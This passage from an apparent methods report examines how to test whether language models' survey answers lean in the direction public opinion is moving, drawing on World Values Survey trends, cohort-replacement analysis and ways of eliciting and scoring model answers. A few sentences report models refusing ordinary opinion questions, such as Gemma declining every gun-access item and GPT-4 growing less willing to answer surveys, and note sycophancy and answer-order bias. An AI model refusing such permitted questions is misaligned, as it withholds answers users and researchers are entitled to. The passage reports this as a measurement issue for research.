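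| Homosexuality can be justified | WVS/EVS | 92 | +0.64 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | WVS/EVS | 45 | +0.53 |
| Divorce can be justified | WVS/EVS | 93 | +0.36 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | WVS/EVS | 16 | +0.34 |
| Abortion can be justified | WVS/EVS | 93 | +0.24 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | WVS/EVS | 35 | +0.14 |
| One should follow instructions at work | WVS/EVS | 60 | 0.00 |
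| Lying can be justified | WVS/EVS | 38 | −0.07 |
| Immigrants should have the same rights | ISSP | 25 | −0.24 |
| Adultery can be justified | WVS/EVS | 37 | −0.25 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | ISSP | 42 | −0.38 |

A rate of +0.64 is fast. In a society where 30 percent of those who take a side think homosexuality can be justified, this rate would raise the figure to about 45 percent in ten years. Much of the list fits growing tolerance, but acceptance of adultery and support for immigrants' rights fell, and acceptance of parents beating children rose.

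A smaller version of the composition problem remains. Each entry compares societies only with themselves, but the number of societies varies from 16 to 93, so different entries describe different parts of the world. Both survey programmes cover a few of the same subjects, which allows a check on the results. In the ISSP, the belief that homosexual relations are wrong fell by 0.50. The belief that premarital sex is wrong fell by 0.20, close to the 0.22 rise in acceptance of premarital sex in the other surveys. The results for abortion are less consistent. The belief that abortion is wrong when a family has a low income fell by only 0.04 in the ISSP. Either the narrower question or the smaller number of societies, 36 rather than 93, could explain the difference.

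The intervals around some of these rates look too narrow. For homosexuality, the analysis of all the data gives an interval of 0.64 to 0.65. The model assumes that every society changes at the same rate on a given issue, so the interval leaves out variation between societies, which matters most for whether there is one trend.

Strimling and colleagues tested whether a common profile exists by splitting the societies randomly into two halves, estimating the changes in each half and correlating them. Over 300 splits, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. They also compared an earlier period with a later one for 25 issues and found a correlation of 0.66. In these tests they entered each issue twice, once for each opposing opinion, with opposite signs. The correlations therefore don't depend on which opinion an analyst codes as high, and they reflect whether the changes share a direction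 as well as whether they rank in the same order.

The random splits show that the global average is fairly stable, but not that individual countries follow it. If opinion were changing in Europe but not in Africa, each random half would include data from both continents, and the halves would still agree.

The study preregistered a test of moral argument theory, which holds that opinion shifts towards the side with better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty. The researchers fixed the method before collecting their data on arguments. They used only sets in which every society had data on every issue, and left out countries with little press freedom. The strength of those arguments correlated with the direction and speed of change at 0.87 across ten issues in 50 societies, and at 0.54 across the fifteen ISSP issues in 14 societies. The second estimate is imprecise, with an interval from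 0.04 to 0.83. The clear exception was immigrants' rights, which the arguments favoured but which did not gain public support.

### Countries that moved apart

Jackson and Medvedev asked whether countries' values were becoming more alike. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries on the 40 value items that the World Values Survey included in all seven waves. They rescaled every item to run from 0 to 1, computed each country's average, and measured how far apart the averages were in each wave. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 items. It grew most on subjects such as homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce and obedience in children, and items like these also dominate a list of moral trends.

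The divergence remained in repeat analyses of countries with at least three, four and five waves, and of 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These analyses tested whether the changing set of countries could also have produced the result. The 33 countries moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, however, with no significant change after that. The overall effect is also small, as a typical country's distance from the global midpoint grew by about 0.003 per wave on the 0-to-1 scale.

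This contradicts the global profile less directly than it may seem to, because countries can move apart while moving in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong on the same 0-to-1 scale, so the gap between them widened by half. Strimling and colleagues similarly found in their own data that societies that put more weight on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity had already moved further when the surveys began, and then changed faster.

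Part of the disagreement could come from the scale. Suppose two societies start at 10 and 40 percent and both move at 0.64 log-odds a decade for thirty years. They end at about 43 and 82 percent. The gap between them has grown from 30 to 39 percentage points, though it hasn't changed in log-odds.

Trends differ between countries in more than speed and scale. On the seven items that diverged most, Jackson and Medvedev found rising support for emancipative values in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, and stable support in Asia and Africa. On some items, countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality for a child fell from 39 to 18 percent between their first and latest surveys, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. Averaging the two countries gives a fall of 2 percentage points, which hides a large change in each.

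The pattern is different for everyday manners. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about how appropriate it is to do things like sing, argue or eat in places like a library or a bus. It could measure change only in the 26 societies where an earlier team had asked about twelve of the behaviours in 2000 to 2003. Its preregistered analysis of change covered 22 of them.

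In those 22 societies, the average rating for crying rose by 0.56 on a six-point scale, and for listening to music on headphones by 0.48. Flirting fell by 0.34 and arguing by 0.31. Crying became more acceptable in every society, and arguing became less acceptable in 86 percent of them. Some norms loosened while others tightened, and overall permissiveness rose by just 0.03 points, so "more permissive" describes the change poorly. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, norms about vulgar behaviour became stricter. The samples were not representative and included many students, and data from two dates can't show when the changes happened. Still, the direction of change for several behaviours was strikingly consistent across countries, though it differed from one behaviour to another.

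### Choosing a global, regional or national vector

A model that names obedience as an important quality for a child 10 percent of the time, for example, can match one country's trend but not another's.

| Comparison | Latest public figure | Change since first survey | Model's offset | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 18 | −21 | −8 | Yes |
| Pakistan | 49 | +17 | −39 | No |
| Average of the two | 33.5 | −2 | −23.5 | Yes, but the trend is near zero |

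A model that named obedience 30 percent of the time would name it more often than the Australian public, where the share has been falling, and less often than the Pakistani public, where it has been rising. It would therefore go against both countries' trends. The public average and the trend must come from the same set of countries, because combining a global trend with an American average, for example, would make the sign of the result hard to interpret.

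The choice of vector depends on the claim. A global vector suits a claim about worldwide moral change, but the analyst should report how many countries moved in the stated direction on each item, and perhaps leave out items on which regions disagree. A national vector suits a claim about one society if there are enough surveys to separate its trend from noise. Regional vectors are a reasonable compromise where countries have only two or three waves each. Jackson and Medvedev found that geographic closeness had become a stronger predictor of similar values, with its standardised effect rising from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. But a region can be too broad, such as "Asia", which would combine Japan with Pakistan.

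For now, any of these vectors built from the World Values Survey must stop at the seventh wave. In December 2025, the European University Institute's data guide *World Values Survey* listed seven waves as available and the eighth as in progress. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, dates the British survey to 2026, and the Dutch project runs until the end of that year. A complete eighth-wave file is therefore unlikely before 2027. The European sister survey, which many researchers merge with the World Values Survey, began a new round in December 2025.

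A global vector can also make a model look ahead of its time only because its opinions are close to those of one part of the world. Suppose a model gave exactly the answers that Finns give today. It would not differ from the Finnish public on any item, but it would be more accepting of homosexuality and divorce than the global average. The worldwide trend is also towards acceptance, so the model would score well for directional agreement.

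## What can gaps between birth cohorts say about where opinion is heading?

Every trend vector so far describes the past. A single survey can also suggest where opinion is heading if it shows differences between birth cohorts. If the young support something that the old oppose, average support should rise as the old die and the young take their place, even if nobody changes their mind. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, trace this idea to a 1965 essay by the demographer Norman Ryder. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from*, applies it to opinion surveys. He writes that people tend to attribute shifts in public opinion to individuals changing their minds and forget that the makeup of the public also changes.

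The simplest projection needs only three numbers. Let $r$ be the share of adults who die and make way for new ones over some period, $L$ the support among these leavers, and $E$ the support among the entrants. If support among everyone else stays at $S$, the average moves from $(1-r)S + rL$ to $(1-r)S + rE$, so

$$\Delta = r\,(E - L)$$

Suppose 40 percent of the oldest quarter of adults support a policy, as do 60 percent of other adults, so overall support is 55 percent. If new adults, 70 percent of whom support the policy, replace the oldest quarter, overall support rises by 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, to 62.5 percent. Support would rise by less than half a point a year, because replacing a quarter of adults takes about seventeen years if 1.5 percent turn over each year.

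The projection assumes that adults keep their views, or that their changes cancel out. In the example, a fall of 10 points among the three quarters who stay would erase the gain. The projection also assumes that future entrants, most of whom are still children, will resemble today's young adults, and that the gap comes from when people were born and not from how old they are. If the gap comes from age, the young will move towards the views of the old as they get older.

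### Splitting past change into two parts

Firebaugh published a method in 1989 for estimating how much of a past trend came from replacement. The analyst regresses individual answers on the survey year and the respondent's birth year:

$$y = a + b_1\,\text{year} + b_2\,\text{birth year} + e$$

The coefficient $b_1$ compares people born in the same year but interviewed at different dates, and $b_2$ compares people born in different years but interviewed at the same date. Between a first survey in year $t_1$ and a last one in year $t_T$, the two parts of the change are

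$$\text{within-cohort change} = b_1\,(t_T - t_1), \qquad \text{replacement} = b_2\,(\bar c_T - \bar c_1)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average birth year of the respondents. It rises more slowly than the calendar when the population is getting older.

On the invented item about closing city centres to cars, support rose from 40 to 60 percent in thirty years. Suppose $b_1$ is 0.3 points a year, $b_2$ is 0.4 points per birth year, and the average birth year rose by 26 years. Within-cohort change then accounts for 9 points (0.3 × 30) and replacement for 10.4 (0.4 × 26). The total of 19.4 is 0.6 points below the true change, because a fitted line rarely passes exactly through the first and last surveys.

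Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this method to 39,772 GSS respondents. The share who said sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. The table gives their estimates in percentage points.

| Period | Within-cohort change | Replacement |
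|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991 to 2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002 to 2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973 to 2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Acceptance hardly changed before 1991 because more accepting cohorts were entering adulthood while existing cohorts were becoming less accepting, and the two changes cancelled out. Later, both cohort replacement and change within cohorts raised acceptance, and change within cohorts contributed much more.

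The effect of cohort replacement was also steadier than the table suggests, because the periods differ in length and the same change in log-odds moves a percentage less when it is near zero. When Kranjac and Wagmiller repeated the analysis in log-odds, replacement contributed 0.452, 0.284 and 0.360 in the three successive periods, or between 0.23 and 0.26 per decade.

### Why age, year and birth year can't be separated

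A person's age equals the survey year minus their birth year. This makes it impossible to estimate separate straight-line effects of all three without some further assumption. Write the effects on an opinion as

$$y = \alpha\,\text{age} + \pi\,\text{year} + \gamma\,\text{birth year}$$

Since age − year + birth year is always zero, adding any number $k$ to $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ while subtracting it from $\pi$ leaves every predicted answer the same. More data therefore won't help us choose among these sets of values.

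Suppose 70 percent of 20-year-olds and 40 percent of 80-year-olds support a policy, a difference of half a point per birth year, and repeated surveys show that support within each cohort stays steady. Birth year may fix people's views for life. Alternatively, ageing may lower support by half a point a year while events raise it by the same amount, so that the two effects cancel out within each cohort. Survey results up to today would be identical in either case.

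Two explanations for the same gap between cohorts can predict different futures. If birth year fixes people's views, average support keeps rising as younger cohorts replace older ones. If ageing was lowering support while events raised it by the same amount, each cohort starts to lose support once the events stop. With a stable mix of ages, the average then stops rising, even though the gap between young and old stays the same.

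Repeated surveys can at least rule out ageing as the only cause in this example, because if it were, each cohort would have lost support from one survey to the next. To go further, an analyst needs an assumption from outside the data. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* describes hundreds of articles on the problem and little agreement about how to solve it. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, attributes about 85 percent of the change in American attitudes to interracial marriage to cohort replacement. That estimate depends on his model's assumptions that the effect of age follows a smooth curve and that the effects of years and cohorts are random deviations around zero.

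Ryder thought that trying to separate the effects of age, events and birth year was a waste of time. Fosse and Winship follow him in describing change within cohorts and differences between them, without claiming to know the cause of either. Firebaugh's method can also be read as purely descriptive. Kranjac and Wagmiller point out that its replacement part still mixes the effects of birth year and age, and its within-cohort part mixes the effects of events and age. The method can still describe where past change came from, but a forecast also depends on whether young people will keep their views.

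Fosse and Winship give an example of how a cohort gap can mislead. They measured how strongly Americans identify with a political party, regardless of which party. Later cohorts were less attached to parties, but each cohort became more attached as it got older. Someone looking at a single survey would see weakly attached young people and might conclude that party loyalty was disappearing, even though many of those young people would become more loyal later.

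### How settled are adult opinions?

Panel surveys can test directly whether adults keep their views. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used the GSS panels of 2006 to 2014, in which NORC interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. They tested 183 items, some of which combine several questions into a scale.

The hard part is telling a lasting change of mind from a careless answer or a passing mood. Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

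$$\hat y_3 = a + \beta\,\big[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1\big]$$

If people waver around a settled view, their first and second answers predict the third equally well, and $\varphi$ is 0.5. If they change their minds and stay changed, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and $\varphi$ moves towards 1. The other parameter, $\beta$, measures how predictable the third answer is overall.

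One item asks whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about 129 would have repeated the new answer at the third interview by chance. The actual number was 147, so only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change.

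$\varphi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most items. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 items, about 40 percent, and no item showed lasting change in more than 5 percent of the sample. All six items on gay rights showed some lasting change, which fits the large within-cohort shift that Kranjac and Wagmiller measured. Another 22 items had a consistent difference by age, and on 14 of them, people aged 30 or younger changed more. For general political views and trust in other people, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30. An analyst who uses 18 to 29 year olds as the "young" group is therefore sometimes measuring opinions that haven't settled yet.

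These results support cohort-based projections less strongly than they appear to. The intercept $a$ absorbs any shift that moves everybody the same way, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, so a slow national drift would leave $\varphi$ at 0.5. Even if only 1 percent of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 15 points in thirty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) also contrasts the stability found in short panels with growing evidence from longer ones that people's values change after major life events.

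In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) followed cohorts through the GSS to study attitudes on subjects including the roles of women and Black Americans, civil liberties for groups such as atheists, and privacy in matters such as the right to die. According to Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*, they used answers from 46,510 Americans between 1972 and 2004 and found that attitudes changed more in a liberal direction than in a conservative one as cohorts aged. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) notes exceptions for premarital sex and divorce, on which both older and younger people became more conservative. Older people remained less liberal overall than those under 40 because they had started out much less liberal.

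The data can't show whether ageing or changing times shifted these cohorts' opinions, but they show that older people's opinions were not fixed. The interviews were with different people each time, so some of the change could also reflect which cohort members had survived. James Davis, the founder of the GSS, excluded respondents over 75 from a 2002 study of cohorts for that reason.

If older cohorts move towards the views of the young, the simple formula predicts the right direction of change but underestimates its size. If they move away from those views, as they did on same-sex relations before 1991, the formula can predict a rise that barely happens.

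### Davis's split of 42 items

In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, Davis compared the two sources of change across 42 GSS items on crime, free speech, politics, race, religion, and sex and gender. He grouped the surveys from 1972 to 1989 into four periods and followed five-year birth cohorts from each period to the next. For each item, he estimated the change within cohorts, which he called "conversion", and subtracted it from the total change to get replacement.

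He measured change with Yule's Q, which compares the odds of a liberal answer in two periods and runs from −1 to 1. By his rule of thumb, Q is about twice the difference in percentages. On whether a communist should be allowed to give a public speech, conversion between the early and late 1970s had a Q of −0.080, a fall of about 4 percentage points in support. Replacement had a Q of +0.065, a rise of about 3 points, so overall support barely changed.

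Across the 42 items, replacement effects were small. They were positive, meaning liberal, in 88 percent of the estimates, and all were above −0.08. Items with a large replacement effect in one period usually had a large one in the next. Conversion effects were larger and much less regular. Between adjacent periods, they were conservative in 64 cases and liberal in 54, and many items that moved right in the late 1970s moved back in the early 1980s.

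The balance between replacement and conversion varied by subject. On race, both moved opinion in a liberal direction. On free speech, and on sex and gender, replacement produced nearly all of the net change. On crime, conservative conversion easily outweighed replacement. The share of Americans who did not favour the death penalty fell from 37 to 28 percent, even though replacement was making crime attitudes slightly more liberal. A projection based on cohort gaps in the early 1970s would have got the direction of crime attitudes wrong for the next fifteen years.

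### Have cohort gaps predicted later change?

In 1954, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed Americans' tolerance of communists and atheists. He expected tolerance to grow as younger, better-educated cohorts replaced older ones. Davis's *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories* tested this by comparing Stouffer's results with answers to the same questions in the GSS of 1972 and 1973. Tolerant answers had risen by about 23 points. Cohort replacement accounted for about 5 of those points, and the higher education of new cohorts for another 4. Tolerance had grown, as Stouffer expected, but the two processes he relied on explained only about two fifths of the increase.

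A similar forecast for attitudes toward same-sex relations would have missed by more. Kranjac and Wagmiller estimate that cohort replacement added 4.8 points in the eighteen years to 1991. An analyst who projected that pace from 1991 to 2018 would have forecast a rise of about 7 points, but the actual rise was about 43.

At the end of the 42-item study, Davis predicted that cohort replacement would keep pushing opinion in a liberal direction for years, because the youngest adults were still more liberal than the average American on 39 of the items. Hout's later comparison of the oldest and youngest cohorts fits this. Davis also expected change within cohorts to matter more and to continue in both directions, which would make the overall trend less liberal. He seems to have been too cautious about this, since within-cohort change up to 2018 was liberal far more often than conservative in Hout's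 larger set of items, although the two studies don't cover the same questions.

These cases and the crime example suggest that a cohort gap is better evidence of the direction of future change than of its size, and it isn't always reliable even for direction. The cases are few and all come from the United States during a long liberal drift, so we can't use them to estimate a success rate. Evidence from other countries is thinner. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* reports that cohort replacement explains a considerable part of the variation in some of the World Values Survey items that changed most steadily.

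### Do the youngest adults still lean the expected way?

A projection also fails if new entrants stop resembling the young people who came before them. Davis found an early case in the 42 items. Among cohorts born before about 1946, each later decade of birth added roughly 5 points of liberalism on average. After that, later cohorts were about as likely to be less liberal as more liberal. For example, support for letting communists speak rose by 8.8 points per decade of birth up to 1946, then fell by 4.5 points per decade.

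Some of the flattening had ordinary causes. Seven items were so close to unanimous that they had little room to rise. Schooling also rose more slowly from one cohort to the next, and when Davis controlled for it, the drop in the average slope roughly halved.

Davis (2002), in *Did Growing Up in the 1960's Leave a Permanent Mark on Attitudes*, returned to the question with 28 items and data up to 1998. Americans who turned 16 in the 1960s were more liberal on every item than those who turned 16 in the 1950s. This pattern did not continue on most items, as the next cohorts were more liberal again on 10 but more conservative on 18.

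Downey, in *You Would Choose Now*, extends the analysis of racial attitudes to the 2024 GSS. About 65 percent of respondents in 1973 chose a law allowing homeowners to refuse to sell to someone because of race, compared with under 20 percent in 2024. Most of the differences between cohorts are among people born from 1900 to 1960, and later cohorts differ very little. Cohort replacement can still lower support, but only while people born before 1960 remain in the population.

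On other items, the youngest adults don't follow a single pattern. Opposition to racial preferences in hiring barely differed between cohorts born from the 1940s to the 1970s, then fell steeply among later ones. The belief that Black Americans are worse off because they have less inborn ability to learn has declined over the decades, but Downey finds signs that it is increasing among cohorts born after 1990. The 2024 GSS also recorded lower acceptance of same-sex relations among 18- to 29-year-olds. These are early signs from small groups, and many of the interviews with people born after 1990 took place in 2021 or later, after NORC changed how it conducts the survey.

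### Using cohort gaps to score a model

Cohort gaps give a second vector against which to compare a model's offsets. For item $i$, the entry is

$$g_i = p_i^{\text{young}} - p_i^{\text{old}}$$

with both shares taken from the latest survey. Multiplying every entry by the share of the population due for replacement turns it into a projected change, but leaves the signs alone. A model agrees with the cohort gap on an item if its offset from the public average has the same sign as $g_i$.

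The choice of age groups can determine whether the gap between cohorts is positive or negative. When Davis looked at the communist speech item in the late 1980s, 67 percent of 20 to 24 year olds gave the tolerant answer, which was lower than the 73 percent of 35 to 39 year olds but higher than the 61 percent of all adults. A projection over the next decade or two should compare the youngest adults with the oldest, because the oldest are the ones they will soon replace. Once the more tolerant 35 to 39 year olds reach old age, new adults with the same views as the 20 to 24 year olds would lower the average.

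Gaps between age groups are noisier than national trends because each group's estimate uses only part of the sample. With 300 people in each age group and shares near 50 percent, the gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap under 8 points could be due to chance. Pooling several recent survey rounds reduces the noise. Estimating the slope $b_2$ from all respondents also reduces it, though a single slope would hide a bend like the one Davis found.

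The past-trend and cohort-gap vectors often point the same way, because past cohort replacement contributed to the trend. Hout found that differences between cohorts exceeded change within them for most GSS variables. A model that matches both vectors has therefore not passed two independent tests. Items on which the vectors point in opposite directions are more informative. Suppose support on the car item has risen for thirty years to 60 percent, but is 55 percent among the young and 65 percent among the old. Model A, at 70 percent, then leans with the past trend and against the cohort gap, while Model B, at 50 percent, does the opposite.

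### The "Generation Gap" study

In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) compared language models directly with human age groups. They put questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to six models, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open models Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They worded the prompt for each question in eight different ways and averaged the models' answers. For people, they averaged the answers within each of six age groups, from 18 to 24 up to 65 and over, in each of 62 countries.

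They sorted the questions into thirteen categories, such as religious values and happiness, and used a statistical technique to compress the answers in each category to three numbers. They then measured the distance between the model and each age group, ranked the six groups from nearest to farthest, and fitted a line through the ranks. A positive slope means older groups were generally farther from the model.

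In the United States, the slope was positive for most categories, and the models were also closer to the young in China. Happiness and well-being was an exception, and the pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria. Liu and colleagues also told ChatGPT to answer as an American of a given age, but in eight of the thirteen categories this did not bring its answers closer to that age group's.

All six models are now old, so the result is best read as a description of past models. The method uses ranks, which ignore the size of differences, so a model that is slightly closer to each younger group gets the same slope as one that is much closer. A model can also be far from every age group. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences pushes models to more extreme positions than any age group holds, and they focused on the pattern across ages for that reason. Distance over a whole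 category also can't show which way a model leans on a particular item.

Even a model that matched young people on every item would not necessarily match future public opinion. Some gaps between young and old reflect stage of life. Party attachment, for example, rises with age, so a model with the weak party loyalty of a 20-year-old does not show where opinion is heading, because those 20-year-olds will become more loyal. Other gaps may close because older people change their minds, or reverse because the next cohort differs from the last.

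A model that matches young people's opinions can also be too far ahead of the public. In the example at the start of this section, 70 percent of entrants support the policy, but the public average after seventeen years is only 62.5. For that date, a model that answers 55 today would be 7.5 points too low, and one that answers 70 would be 7.5 points too high. If replacement were the only cause of change and every new cohort entered at 70 percent, the public average would take more than sixty years to reach 70.

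## How is a model's agreement with a trend scored?

An analyst scores directional agreement by comparing, for each survey item, the model's offset from the current public average with the long-term trend in public opinion. The averages and trends come from surveys, but the model's answers can depend heavily on how researchers ask for them.

### Four ways to get an answer

In a forced choice, researchers show the model an item and its answer options and tell it to reply with exactly one. On a yes-or-no item, the model's score is therefore either 0 or 100 percent. If 68 percent of the public thinks marijuana should be legal, the model's offset from the public can only be +32 or −68 points. The offset doesn't show how close the model came to giving the other answer.

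A model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of probabilities, so its reply to the same question may differ each time. Researchers therefore ask the question many times and record how often the model chooses each option. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) uses only five replies per question, so each option's share can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Even with 100 replies, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

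Some studies instead use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared greedy decoding with sampling on 143 items from the World Values Survey, using four small models of seven to nine billion parameters. He rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between model and public. When he told Mistral-7B to reason before answering, it differed from the American public by 0.022 with sampling and by 0.188 with greedy decoding. That change is larger than the difference between the German and Iranian publics, which is 0.069. His averages became stable after about 100 sampled runs, while most earlier studies used between one and ten.

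Recent models often give the same answer every time they are asked a question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 82.7 percent of item-model pairs produced identical answers in all 33 draws. For those pairs, repeated sampling gives a score of 0 or 100 percent, as a forced choice does.

Token probabilities can reveal a leaning that doesn't show up in repeated replies, because researchers read the model's probability for each answer letter directly. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes several versions of this method. One reads the probabilities at the first token of the reply, another restricts the model to the answer options, and another supplies the opening words of the reply and reads the probabilities that follow. Many companies disclose only the few most probable tokens, so the probabilities of some options may be unavailable. The probabilities can also fail to match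 what the model goes on to write, according to research that Ma and colleagues cite.

A verbalized distribution, the percentages a model states for each option, needs only one reply. In *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate people, verbalized distributions beat token probabilities for every tested model that had been trained to follow instructions. Verbalized distributions can also differ sharply from the choices a model makes when asked repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on travel destinations. The model named only two destinations in 300 separate replies, but a single verbalized distribution covered about 35. The test did not involve opinions, but it shows that repeated choices can hide variety and that verbalized distributions can add it.

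Analysts must also decide how to turn a model's probabilities into an answer. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) told models that return a probability for every point on a rating scale to answer as particular employees, then compared the results with a real survey. Averaging the probabilities over employees produced distributions much closer to the human ones than first rounding each answer to a whole scale point. A test of directional agreement should likewise keep unrounded values, since rounding can erase or enlarge a small offset.

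### What the model would say and what people would say

Asking a model what a population would say tests its knowledge of public opinion, so a model with accurate knowledge would have an offset of zero on every item. Model A, for example, should answer that 60 percent of the public supports closing city centres to cars, even though it answers yes 70 percent of the time when asked for its own view.

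Any remaining offset would reflect mistakes about the public. For example, a model whose training data ended several years ago might report 57 percent and seem to lean against the trend only because its information was old.

When a prompt asks a model for "your own view as percentages", a reply of 70 percent could still mean how often the model would say yes, how strongly it agrees or how many people it expects to agree. The prompts in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* also included five sample distributions to teach the model the format. These look like poll results, so they may encourage the model to describe a poll instead of its own view.

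Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review how researchers apply two principles of psychological testing to models. A reliable test gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. A model's stated estimate of public opinion could be reliable without being a valid measure of the model's own answers. The main score for directional agreement should therefore come from direct questions, using repeated replies or token probabilities. Estimates of the public's answers are worth collecting as a separate result.

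### Refusals, option order, wording and model versions

When a model declines to answer an item, analysts can drop the item or score the refusal as the middle of the scale. Dropping items changes which trends the test covers. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Google's Gemma refused every question on access to guns. Dropping those questions could remove one of the few subjects on which American opinion has recently become more conservative.

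Scoring refusals as neutral can hide real differences. The same audit found that two releases of xAI's Grok differed in whom they answered and in the answers they gave. When the researchers scored refusals as 5, the neutral value, the two releases looked similar, with averages of 5.10 and 4.72. Willingness to answer can also change quickly. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4 became less willing to answer opinion surveys between March and June 2023. A report should therefore give the refusal rate for each item alongside the score.

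The order of the answer options affects small models most. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order moved the average answer of a model with about 3.5 billion parameters by roughly 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recent tests of other models found much smaller effects. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found an average change of 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, which chance could explain. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports an average shift of 2.1 points towards the option listed first.

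A small average can still hide large exceptions. In follow-up questions for the same study, GPT-5-mini moved 15.8 points towards the first option in one format and 23.3 points towards the last option in a yes-or-no format. Showing each order half the time balances out most of this effect without adding questions.

Changes in wording often matter more. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put 24 political issues to nine models, first as direct questions and then in four other ways. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, or 55 percent, the model kept the same stance across all five versions. Wording can also create a false finding. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points higher on an economic scale in Spanish than in English, but the difference vanished when the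 researchers reworded the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and larger models are generally less sensitive to rewording. But all the models tested on World Values Survey items were still sensitive to it, according to research summarised in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026).

Asking the model several paraphrases of each item would show how much the wording affects its answers, but a paraphrase can turn the item into a different question. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol misread an incomplete survey question when rewriting it without seeing the answer options. None of its five versions fitted the original options, but all five fitted when the prompt included them. The public answered only the original wording, so the main result should come from that version and the margin of error from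 the paraphrases. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can automate these checks and others, such as reversing the options and removing "don't know".

The model behind a product name can change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) recorded a sudden shift in GPT-4o's answers at the start of October 2024, when a new version replaced the old one. Answers from several Claude and GPT models also shifted together on 3 September, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

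Scores can rise or fall between successive versions of a model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports political even-handedness scores of 64.7 percent for GPT-5, 43.0 for GPT-5.2 and 57.2 for GPT-5.5. These scores don't measure opinions, but they suggest that a result for one version may not hold for the next. Companies also withdraw old models, as xAI did with Grok 3, so researchers should record the exact version and date and keep every reply.

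### Five ways to score the agreement

For each of $n$ items, indexed by $i$, let $d_i$ be the model's offset and $t_i$ the change in public opinion over $L$ years, both in percentage points.

Sign agreement is the share of items on which the offset and the trend have the same sign:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d_i t_i > 0\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Every item counts equally, so a one-point change in public opinion affects the score as much as a twenty-point one.

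Cosine similarity gives more weight to items with large offsets and large trends:

$$\cos(d,t) = \frac{d\cdot t}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}, \qquad d\cdot t = \sum_i d_i t_i, \qquad \lVert d\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

The score is 1 when the model's offsets from the public are proportional to the trends, 0 when the products of offset and trend sum to zero across items, and −1 when the offsets are proportional to the trends but in the opposite direction. It does not depend on the overall size of the offsets, so a model that differs from the public by a tenth of the trend on every item scores the same as one that differs by twice the trend.

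Correlation first subtracts the average offset $\bar d$ and the average trend $\bar t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

A high correlation means that the model is further ahead of the public on items where opinion has moved more. A regression with an intercept measures the same pattern in points:

$$d_i = a + b\,t_i + e_i$$

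The slope $b$ is the predicted change in offset for each additional point of trend. The intercept $a$ is the predicted offset for an item with no trend, and $e_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s actual offset and the line's prediction.

"Years ahead" converts the size of the offsets into time:

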